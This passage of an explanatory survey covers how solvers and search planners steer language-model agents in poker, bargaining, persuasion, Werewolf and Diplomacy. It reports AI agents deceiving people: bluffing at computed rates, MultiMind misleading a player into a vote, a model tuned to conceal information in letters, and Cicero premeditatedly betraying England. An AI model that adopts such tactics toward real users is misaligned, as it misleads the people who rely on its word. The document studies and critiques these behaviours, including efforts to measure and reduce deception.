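| Slumbot, a solver-based program that won a 2018 competition | −194 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −204 ± 44 |

GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone lost the same amount. Together, they lost less than half that amount. The test of the rules alone was harsh because it always took the first action the budget allowed. Some of the benefit probably came from helping models read the table correctly. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as having no pair.

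PokerSkill still lost to GTO Wizard, and it relies indirectly on solvers. Li and colleagues say that solver study informed its expert-written rules, which include tables of how often to play each starting hand. Still, the results show that a language model can play well without querying a solver at each move, provided that another component narrows its choices.

### When the other side does not play the equilibrium

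In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average over both seats, whatever the opponent does. Bargaining has no such guarantee, because an equilibrium demand is the best one only if the other side also plays its equilibrium strategy.

Two entrants in the GLEE competition ran into this problem. GLEE agents bargain, negotiate prices and try to persuade buyers, against a mix of people and other agents. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered an agent that used fixed rules and message templates, with no language model during play. For open-ended bargaining over a shrinking pot, the standard equilibrium gives the player making the offer this share:

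share = (1 − δₒ) / (1 − δₘ × δₒ)

δ is the fraction of value that a player keeps after each round of delay, with *m* for the agent and *o* for its opponent. If the agent keeps 95% and the opponent keeps 80%, the agent should demand 0.20 / 0.24, or 83% of the pot. The opponent should accept the other 17% because it loses a fifth of its value with each round of delay. But in similar games with a known final round, Srivastava and Aqlan estimated that a typical AI opponent in that position held out for about 30%.

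They replayed logged games with different strategies. Where the opponent's recorded decisions showed what would have happened, pure equilibrium play ranked about 5 to 8 percentile points below their final rules, which adjusted demands to what past players had obtained. Always splitting the pot evenly did about as badly as equilibrium play. Their entry came 26th of 71 ranked accounts.

Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, used a solver to choose the numbers and a language model to write the messages. In the persuasion game, the solver calculates how often a seller should recommend a bad product. Suppose 40% of products are good, a good one is worth $15 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $10. The formula is:

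bluff rate = (0.4 × (15 − 10)) / (0.6 × (10 − 0)) = 1/3

If the seller recommends every good product and a third of the bad ones, two-thirds of its recommendations are good. A recommended product is then worth $10 on average, just enough for the buyer to pay the price.

That calculation assumes that the buyer judges each round separately. Live buyers remembered earlier rounds, and one discovered bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game, so the seller lost more than the bluff had earned. Arnold limited bluffing in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams. These limits protect the seller's income, and the payoff function still penalizes a lie only when it loses sales.

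### When the model writes the game

Developers wrote the rules and payoffs for these poker and bargaining systems by hand. For a new situation, a language model could write them as code. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had GPT-4o translate descriptions of 18 games into code for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria. They ran each translation five times and checked the results by hand.

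GPT-4o translated all 18 games correctly at least once. It was right every time for the seven games in which players can see everything, but for only four of the eleven with hidden information. Across those eleven, 15 of 55 attempts (27%) were wrong. The difficult part is recording which situations a player cannot tell apart, and a negotiation involves many such situations.

On another set of 112 descriptions, nearly all of games with two players and two moves each, the system translated 102 correctly on the first attempt and the rest on the second. But Deng and colleagues stopped at the first correct answer, and a user who doesn't already know the right translation wouldn't know when to stop.

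In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro read a game's rules and five recorded playthroughs, then wrote Python code for the legal moves, their effects and the payoffs. Automatic tests compared the code with the recordings, and the model revised the code until it passed or the attempts ran out. A search planner then used the code to choose moves. In nine of ten games, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

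The code was accurate for all five games without hidden information. It passed at least 98% of tests on new games for four of the five with hidden information, but only about 75% for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. The planner also needs code that infers what the other player might be holding. In a bargaining game, that code passed every test when the recordings revealed the hidden information afterwards. When they never revealed it, the code passed all its training tests but only 67% of the tests on new games. Real negotiations are usually like the second case, since the other side rarely discloses its limits even after a deal.

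A world model can pass every test and still make an agent lose more often. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, left one rule out of a board game's description. The rule, which decided the winner by counting pieces if the game reached its move limit, settled only 2.5% of games played at random but about half of those between competent players. Code without the rule could get a perfect score when tested against randomly played games. An agent planning with that code won 40% of its games, while one using correct code would have won about half.

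The chance that random games miss a rule is (1 − r)ᴺ, where *r* is the fraction of random games in which the rule matters and *N* is the number of games checked. For this rule, 20 games would miss it 60% of the time and 100 games 8% of the time. Even when the games exposed the error, models from the GPT-5 family did not fix it. They encoded the rules they were told about but did not work out the missing one from examples, however many they saw.

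In a second game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, code with a faulty belief function passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. Similarly, a car sale might have a clause that lets the seller keep the deposit if the buyer withdraws. Random offers would rarely trigger it, but a shrewd seller might base a whole strategy on it.

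*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a system for situations that, unlike board games, have no correct answer to test against. A language model reads a description of a conflict, identifies two players, proposes up to ten strategies for each, and assigns a payoff to every combination of strategies. An ordinary program then computes the equilibria from those payoffs.

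A small error in those numbers can change the result. Suppose the model describes the game of firm and soft but gives each side 1.2 for a collapse instead of 0, perhaps because it assumes that both can easily find someone else to deal with. Being firm now gives a higher score whether the other side is firm (1.2 against 1) or soft (3 against 2), so the only equilibrium is for both to be firm. Two agents following the solver would reach a collapse every time, and each would actually get 0.

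## Search planners that choose what to say

A search planner tries out possible continuations of a conversation and scores them. Unlike a game solver, it only has to find one speaker's next message. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search, which has been very successful at the board game Go.

### The four steps

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, applied the method to persuasion. Their system, GDP-Zero, asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The conversation so far is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible next move, such as telling a personal story or asking for a donation. The search repeats four steps:

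1. **Select.** The program follows the most promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Extend.** It adds a new move there.
3. **Simulate.** It plays out the rest of the conversation, or estimates how it would end, and scores the result.
4. **Pass the score back.** It updates the average score of every move on the path.

In the standard version, the program selects the branch with the highest value of:

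average score + c × √(ln N / n)

*N* is the number of times the search has visited the point where the branches divide, *n* is the number of times it has tried this branch, and *c* sets how strongly it favors branches it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1.4 and *N* is 12. One reply averages 0.6 over 10 visits, and another averages 0.5 over 2.

first reply: 0.6 + 1.4 × √(ln 12 / 10) = 1.30

second reply: 0.5 + 1.4 × √(ln 12 / 2) = 2.06

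The search tries the second reply next because two visits are too few to rule it out. If that reply keeps averaging 0.5, the search returns to the first one after six more visits.

GDP-Zero uses a variant of this formula. To score a conversation, GDP-Zero adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and has ChatGPT answer several times as the listener. ChatGPT also proposes the moves and writes the speaker's lines. The search tree stores types of move instead of exact words, and the program samples different wordings when it revisits a branch, so that one odd reply doesn't distort everything after it.

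In live conversations, 40 people talked to GDP-Zero and 35 to ChatGPT without a planner. On five-point scales, GDP-Zero scored as more convincing (4.38 vs. 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 vs. 2.96). The lower manipulation score is encouraging, but it measures how the conversation felt. Someone who believed a false claim about the charity would have had no reason to rate the conversation as more manipulative.

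A search can only choose among the moves it is given. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) point out in *SYMPHONY* that repeated samples from one language model tend to be very similar, so they use several different models to get more varied moves.

### MultiMind

In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a search planner for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short form of Werewolf with one night and one vote. In their version, one of five players is a werewolf. After three rounds of discussion, everyone votes, and the village wins if the werewolf gets the most votes or ties for the most.

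A language model reduces each remark to codes such as "player 2 suspects player 4". A small neural network reads these codes, along with each speaker's facial expression and tone of voice, and estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 games between language-model agents, which reported their suspicions after every speech. For games with people, they trained it further on recordings of human players.

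The planner builds the agent's next turn piece by piece. It picks one of 64 combinations of expression and tone, then up to three statements. Each statement supports a player, suspects a player or says what role a player has. The player can be the speaker, so "I am the seer" is one of the options. The reward is:

R = −(sum of the other players' suspicion of the speaker)

Suppose the other four players would suspect the agent with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if it said nothing, which gives a reward of −1.0. If accusing player 3 lowers these to 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the reward rises to −0.6. After 500 rounds of search, the planner takes the best combination it has found, and a language model puts it into words. The expression and tone appear as text labels next to the message. The search covers only this one turn and does not simulate the other players' replies.

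The objective is the same for an honest villager and a werewolf, and it does not include whether a statement is true. The network's input includes only what players have said and shown in public, so a real seer and a werewolf pretending to be one would get the same score for the same claim at the same point in the discussion. A werewolf mostly needs to avoid suspicion, but villagers also have to find the werewolf. The planner could have a villager join in a false accusation against another villager if that drew attention away from the speaker.

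The researchers ran 400 games with players drawn at random from MultiMind and four other agents. MultiMind won 70.9% of its games as the werewolf, compared with 67.1% for the next-best agent, and 44.4% on the village side, compared with 37.2% for the next-best agent. As the werewolf, it received 1.05 votes per game, while the others received 1.20 to 1.44. It played the werewolf only 86 times, so its higher win rate in that role could be due to chance.

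They also tested how much the search itself contributed by having each version play 50 games on each side against agents that used a simple prompt and no planner. An agent no better than its opponents would win 50% of its games overall.

| Search method | Options scored per turn | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 200 | 51% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 500 | 66% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,000 | 67% |
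| Breadth-first search | 500 | 61% |
| Random sampling | 500 | 57% |
| Depth-first search | 500 | 44% |

Scoring 500 options instead of 200 made a clear difference. The lead over random sampling and breadth-first search is small enough to be chance, so the search method may matter less than the number of options scored. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the small network to predict suspicion gave about the same result with 200 options (53%), but planning took 634 seconds instead of 4.4.

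Eight volunteers then played ten games each with four agents. They cast 0.19 votes per game against MultiMind, compared with 0.22 against the next-best agent and 0.32 against the simplest one. Each agent appeared about 64 times, so MultiMind's lead over the next-best agent was about two votes in total. The paper includes a conversation in which MultiMind misled a person into voting against another player.

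A later Werewolf agent by some of the same researchers has no search planner. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work out the other players' roles. It earned a point for each correct conclusion and lost one for each wrong one. It also lost points for citing evidence that made no difference to its conclusions, which the researchers checked by deleting the evidence and asking again. Playing on the village side against agents running Qwen2.5-72B, it won 52% of games, compared with 24% for the village when both sides ran Qwen2.5-72B. The training rewards truth only in the agent's conclusions about other players, so the agent could still lie to them.

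### Planners for persuasion and debate

*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes NRPA-GD, a planner that simulates whole conversations in batches. After each batch, it makes the moves from the best conversation more likely in the next one. With four equally likely moves and a step size of 1, one update raises such a move's chance from 25% to about 48%. In the deeper version, each batch consists of smaller searches of the same kind.

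The reward is 1 if the conversation succeeds, minus 0.001 for each turn. In bargaining over goods from Craigslist, both versions closed every deal. Acting for the buyer, the version with the shallower search obtained 64% of the distance between the seller's target price and the buyer's. The version with the deeper search finished in fewer turns (2.61 vs. 3.11) but obtained only 52%. The reward as described does not include the price, so a search that finds a higher reward need not find a better price. With three other language models, the extra depth changed this share by only about two percentage points in either direction.

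Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, present TreeDebater, which does not use Monte Carlo search. Before a debate, it writes out possible attacks on each claim, replies to those attacks, and so on. It then scores each claim by assuming that the opponent will choose the best attack:

strength = own score − γ × strength of the best counterargument

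γ reduces the weight of later replies, since the opponent may not make them. If γ is 0.8, a claim that scores 0.8 but faces a counterargument of 0.7 has a strength of 0.24. A claim that scores 0.7 and faces only a counterargument of 0.2 has a strength of 0.54, so it is the better choice. During the debate, a second tree records which claims each side has made and which have come under attack.

When TreeDebater ran on DeepSeek-V3, human judges rated its speeches 4.01 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, compared with 3.47 for an earlier debate system. In full debates, 40% of votes shifted toward TreeDebater and 30% toward its rival, though judges found TreeDebater's rebuttals and closing speeches slightly less persuasive.

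| System | What the planner rewards | Who stands in for the listener | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | Simulated willingness to donate | The same language model | Ratings from people who talked to it |
| MultiMind | Low suspicion of the speaker | A small network trained on reported suspicions | Games won |
| NRPA-GD | Success in few turns | The same language model | Success with simulated listeners, and persuasiveness as judged by ChatGPT |
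| TreeDebater | Arguments that survive the best reply | Argument-scoring models and a simulated audience | Persuasiveness ratings and votes from people |

None of these studies measured honesty. The closest is GDP-Zero's rating for manipulation.

The choice of simulated listener matters because a planner will use whatever persuades that listener, including arguments that work only because of its quirks. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how far simulated listeners shifted when GPT-5 argued for a proposition and when it argued against it. The two shifts differed by an average of 0.154 when an ordinary language model played the listener, and by 0.077 when a separate network tracked the listener's beliefs. A planner tested on the ordinary language model could look persuasive because it was arguing for the easier side.

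Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, note that some simulated listeners agree too readily and others never give in. Their simulator stores the listener's beliefs, desires and intentions, and changes them only after a remark it classifies as an attempt to influence the listener. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this simulator did about as well as planners based on GPT-5.5. The model is still rewarded for the outcome. In the charity task, the reward is 1 if the listener has promised to donate and hasn't withdrawn the promise by the end.

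### Training against deception

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, changed the objective by training the language model itself. They measured deception by its effect on the listener:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance before) / number of the speaker's turns

For each fact, the distance is the gap between the listener's belief and the truth. Suppose a house has a new roof but no garage, and a buyer starts at 50% on both, for a total distance of 1. If one remark from the seller raises the buyer's belief in a garage to 90%, the total distance rises to 1.4. The misalignment is the increase, 0.4.

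This measure agreed with human ratings of deception better than four alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.79. But it combines all the facts into one total, so honesty about one fact can offset a lie about another. If the seller also raises the buyer's belief that the roof is new to 90%, the distance falls back to 1 and the misalignment to 0.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reduce misalignment in conversations where a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's score of 0.49. Telling a larger Llama model to be truthful did not work, and its misalignment score was 0.75.

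The trained model also did worse at the task, with a reward of 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honesty may not be the reason, since a version trained only for task reward, with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40. Another version, fine-tuned on a filtered set of conversations, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept a reward of 0.52. All the listeners were language models that were not told to be suspicious, and the main model was tested on the same measure it was trained to improve.

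A planner could use a similar penalty without retraining the language model. MultiMind already predicts what each listener will believe, so its reward could subtract points for making them suspect someone the agent knows is innocent.

Developers can also use an added component to make a language model less honest. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues used a solver to choose prompts for a language model playing a professor, who writes recommendation letters and gains whenever a company hires a student, strong or weak. The safety-trained language models struggled to hide or blur information, which slowed the solver down. The researchers therefore had another model rate how much each letter concealed, and the professor model used that feedback to revise its letters.

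### Steadiness over a conversation

Language models need help keeping to what they have said. In one negotiation in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), an agent proposed to take two units of stone and eight of wood, and its partner agreed. When it had to choose, the agent did not mention the agreement in its reasoning and claimed ten units of wood.

A planner could prevent this by storing the agreement and ruling out moves that break it, but neither GDP-Zero nor MultiMind does so. Both search again at every turn, and a reply that contradicts an earlier one loses points only if the simulated listener reacts badly to it. MultiMind's network reads the whole discussion and may have learned that contradictions look suspicious, but the researchers did not test this. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) describes a suitable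 test, a competition in which judges rate whether an agent contradicts itself and whether its votes match what it has said.

The best evidence of greater consistency comes from TreeDebater. In rebuttals, it often returned to its own earlier claims, as expert human debaters do, while the rival system mostly answered the latest speech. When the researchers removed the tree that records the debate, TreeDebater lost track of earlier points. This suggests that the consistency came from the record, which works more like a belief tracker, rather than from searching ahead. Users also rated GDP-Zero as more coherent than ChatGPT alone (4.42 vs. 4.06), but a high coherence rating doesn't show that a system keeps its promises.

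The experiments therefore show that search makes a speaker better at achieving the scored goal, but give little evidence that it makes the speaker steadier. Planning over a longer conversation could even make the speaker less steady. Li and colleagues note that a sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly might tell the truth at first to build trust, then deceive the receiver later.

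## How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, first decides on its actions and then writes messages that fit them, whereas GDP-Zero and MultiMind use search to choose what to say. Meta released Cicero's code in 2022 with a paper and a long supplement, making it the most fully documented agent that combines a planner with a language model.

### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, in which no promise is binding. Then all players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. When two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players make little progress unless they persuade others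 to help them.

A player who gains 18 centers wins outright. If nobody did, Cicero's games ended after the game year 1908, and each player's score was the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 14.3%.

### One turn

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would benefit from ending. Cicero suggests a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and England replies.

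Cicero starts by predicting what every player will do. A language model trained on human games takes as input the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations, and assigns probabilities to each player's possible orders.

An agent that relied on this prediction alone would be easy to manipulate. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes a player who says they are glad the agent has agreed to leave Paris. In human games, people mostly write such messages after a real agreement, so the model may predict the move even when there was no agreement and leaving would be a blunder. In another example, the model gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium.

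A planner therefore refines the prediction by considering how good each move would be for the player making it. It also chooses a single move for Cicero, which becomes half of an intent. An intent is the set of planned moves for the speaker and the listener that a message is based on.

The other half is a move for the listener. The planner lists moves that the listener might plausibly make and that people might plausibly propose in such a conversation, then picks the one best for Cicero. A message can therefore truthfully describe what Cicero plans to do and also make a request that serves Cicero's interests.

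The dialogue model writes several candidate messages based on the intent, filters reject the bad ones, and Cicero sends one of the rest. Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan when the turn ends.

In the example, Cicero's plan depends on England's answer. If England offers to leave the English Channel in return for Cicero withdrawing its fleet, Cicero puts the chance that England will leave at 85% and withdraws the fleet. If England says it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack, and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England also asks Cicero to move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend against England.

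Because Cicero can change a plan after announcing it, a message can be true when Cicero sends it and false by the end of the turn. The pace of its online games also caused mismatches between messages and plans. As Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a separate machine handled each conversation and another updated the orders. New messages from other players did not interrupt a machine that was already writing, so a message to England could be based on a plan that did not account for what Germany had just said.

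### Planning close to human play

The planner can't rely only on imitating people, because it would copy their errors and act on false claims about agreements. Training it only by having it play against itself is also risky, because it may learn habits that people don't share. An earlier Diplomacy agent trained this way played badly with humans.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Each player maximizes:

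U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

π is the player's strategy, which gives a probability to each possible move. u(π) is its expected score, given what the others are likely to do. τ is the imitation model's prediction, known as the anchor policy. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all moves a

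The divergence is 0 when the two are identical. The weight λ sets how heavily a departure is penalized. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose the imitation model gives Italy an 80% chance of supporting Cicero and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking would raise Italy's expected score by 0.03. The planner's prediction depends heavily on λ:

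| λ | Predicted chance that Italy attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.03 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

In Diplomacy without conversation, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did, and played much better.

Nobody knows in advance which λ fits a given opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single λ with a range of values, each standing for a different type of player. In 200 games without conversation, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. Cicero uses the same method, with six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3.

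Private conversations complicate the planning. If Cicero and Italy plot against Austria, the planner should not predict that Austria will defend itself against a plot it hasn't heard about. Cicero therefore runs a separate calculation for each pairing of itself with another player, using only the messages between those two. It then combines the results, adjusting for other players' private deals.

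The planner estimates expected scores by looking one turn ahead and passing the resulting position to a value function, a neural network that predicts each player's final score. The team trained this network through self-play, with a penalty for departing from how humans usually play. The network receives the board and recent moves but no messages.

### How much a promise counts

Once it has predicted everyone else's moves, Cicero chooses the move *a* with the highest total of:

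u(a) + λ × ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

This is the same objective as before, applied to a player who picks one move with certainty. The divergence is then −ln τ(a), so subtracting λ times the divergence adds λ × ln τ(a). The conversation directly affects Cicero's choice through this second term, because τ(a) is the probability that a human would make this move after the same messages.

Suppose Cicero has promised to support Italy. The imitation model gives the promised move a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal 0.01.

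promise: 0.003 × ln 0.9 = −0.0003

betrayal: 0.003 × ln 0.01 = −0.0138

The dialogue term gives the promised move an advantage of 0.0135. Values are expected final scores, where the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.143, so this advantage equals 1.35 percentage points of the total score, or about 9% of an average player's share. If Cicero expected to finish with the average score of 14.3% by keeping its word, it would break its word for any move that raised its expected score above about 15.6%.

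That advantage is small compared with the gain from one extra center. If six players have five centers each and the seventh has four, a player with five scores 25/166, or 15.1%. Taking one center from another player with five raises that score to 36/168, or 21.4%. The gain is 6.4 points, nearly five times what the promise is worth. If nothing else changed, a betrayal that raised the chance of finishing with that extra center by 22 percentage points would be enough to change the choice.

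Because the rule uses a logarithm, making the betrayal ten times less likely adds only 0.0069 to the advantage of the promise. Even if the imitation model gave the betrayal a chance of 1 in 10,000, that advantage would be only 0.027. The conversation can also rule out a move earlier. The planner considers only the moves with the highest probability under the imitation model, up to 35 per player, so a very improbable betrayal might never reach the final comparison.

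Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this λ is small. They say it makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with the dialogue when several moves have similar values. The dialogue term is therefore close to a tie-breaker.

Cicero uses a lower λ for itself than for some of the players it models. For a player with a λ of 0.3, the same difference in probability would count for 1.35, more than the entire score. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the lower value so that Cicero could depart from the most likely human move when that move was poor.

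The weight also varied during a game, though the supplement doesn't make it entirely clear how. Brown and colleagues multiplied "all" values of λ by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would play a human-like range of openings. If this included the final rule, the promise in the example would be worth 0.135 on that turn, almost as much as an average player's whole score. They also raised λ when the game's outcome was uncertain and lowered it when the outcome was nearly settled.

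The dialogue term rewards whatever people tend to do after a similar conversation, even if that means breaking a promise. If human players in Cicero's position usually betrayed their ally, the term would favor betrayal.

Messages also affect the expected score, because they change what Cicero expects others to do. If Italy believes the promise and sends its army elsewhere, both a joint attack with Italy and an attack on the territory Italy has left undefended may become more valuable. Cicero has more difficulty accounting for the harm of losing Italy's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and does not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

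### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

The planner's choice would make little difference to the conversation unless the language model's messages depended on it. The team therefore trained the model to predict each message from the board, the conversation and the intent behind the message. They started with a model of 2.7 billion parameters and used 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy.

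The records did not include players' intents, so the team had to infer them. The moves that players finally made were an unreliable substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans after writing a message. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked Belgium, training on the final moves would have taught the model to promise support when the plan was to attack.

The team therefore trained a separate model on a "truthful" subset of the games to infer the moves that a message implied. To select this subset, they used a dialogue model to estimate, for each turn, how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

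The team then used this intent model to label every message in the training data. The model was given the conversation only up to the message it was labeling, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The team also added a line from each player saying they had entered the agreed orders, which prompted the model to treat the proposal as settled.

Each of these steps improved the labels on a test set of 194 messages whose implied orders the researchers had written down. The basic intent model included the right orders in 77% of cases. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the lines of agreement raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

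The truthful subset shaped the labels, but the dialogue model also learned from messages in which players lied. Each lie was labeled with the plan it described, so the model learned to write what a player with that plan would say. Cicero's honesty about its own moves therefore depends on the planner. If a developer supplied a false plan, the same dialogue model could write a convincing lie without retraining.

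### Messages checked against plans

To test whether intents worked, two expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations. The messages came from three versions of the model, all without filters. The players judged whether each message was consistent with the board, whether it was consistent with the agent's planned moves, and whether it was notably better than an average human's.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
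|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. The plain language model, which was not given a plan, produced 30 conflicting messages, so 76% of its messages still fit the plan. That 76% is the baseline, rather than zero, because many messages fit several plans and a vague one can fit almost any.

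The two raters were members of the research team and had picked the situations because they were interesting. They did not know which version had written each message. Their ratings measure how well the messages matched the plan at the time of writing, but word-deed consistency also depends on whether the plan changed before the turn ended.

### Filters

Cicero's filters check messages for nonsense, contradictions of the plan and strategic mistakes. To catch nonsense, the team trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages with the wrong place name or a missing "not". In an evaluation on 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. They rejected 53% of what the dialogue model wrote during live games.

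The intent filter checks whether a message contradicts Cicero's own planned move. A model estimates the probability of that move without the message, then again as if Cicero had sent it. If the probability falls by more than a small threshold, the filter rejects the message. For example, if Cicero plans to move to Belgium, a message saying that it will stay in London should lower the estimate.

In a test set of 1,013 messages, 20 contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 13 of them (65%). Because that sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The filter also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 240. An expert who reviewed its decisions in other games found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that many were bad or empty and the dialogue was better without them.

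An agent that writes from its real plan may tell an opponent where it is about to attack, and Cicero's value filter is meant to catch such messages. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates the expected score of its own planned move. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it drops the worst three messages and picks at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

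Together, the intent and value filters favor messages that neither contradict the plan nor reveal too much of it. Cicero can therefore keep a planned attack secret from its target without stating anything false. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

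Some contradictions still got through. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move a unit to Venice and later told Italy that it was "not a fan" of that move. The intent filter could easily miss this because it checks a message against Cicero's own planned move, not against its earlier advice to another player.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. The players were anonymous, and the team did not tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they were playing against an AI. Cicero sent 5,277 messages. One player later mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but nobody identified Cicero as an AI during play.

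Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, and its six opponents shared the rest, averaging 12.4% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The conversations changed Cicero's orders. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They counted how often Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with the final orders and would have happened 2.1 times with the initial ones. For human players, the figure was 3.5 times per game.

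It is less clear whether tying messages to plans helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, while a version with no intents and no filters averaged 35.5%. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5%, which is about average for a seven-player game.

Brown and colleagues do not take this as evidence against intents. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most, whatever the messages said. Removing the filters let more messages through. Human players would probably have reacted worse than the agents to nonsense and contradictions, but the team did not test this by entering a version without intents in the league.

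Later language models can play the full game of Diplomacy without being trained on it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models in a scaffold that scores each relationship from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally and updates the score after each round of negotiation. Cicero kept no such record. Its developers describe it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Later researchers dispute this, including in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which checks Cicero's messages against its moves.

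## Whether Cicero kept its word

Meta called Cicero "largely honest" because it wrote each message from the plan it had at that moment. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, went further in a tweet quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, writing that the team had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab", though it sometimes changed its mind. Andrew Goff, answering questions on Reddit from the team's MetaAI_Official account, said Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message it had meant.

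Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then carried out, and that Cicero violated both conditions. Meta's defense covers only the first condition, so a broken promise counts against it only if Cicero already had a different plan when it made the promise.

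### Four examples from the transcripts

The most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the attack before making its promise to England.

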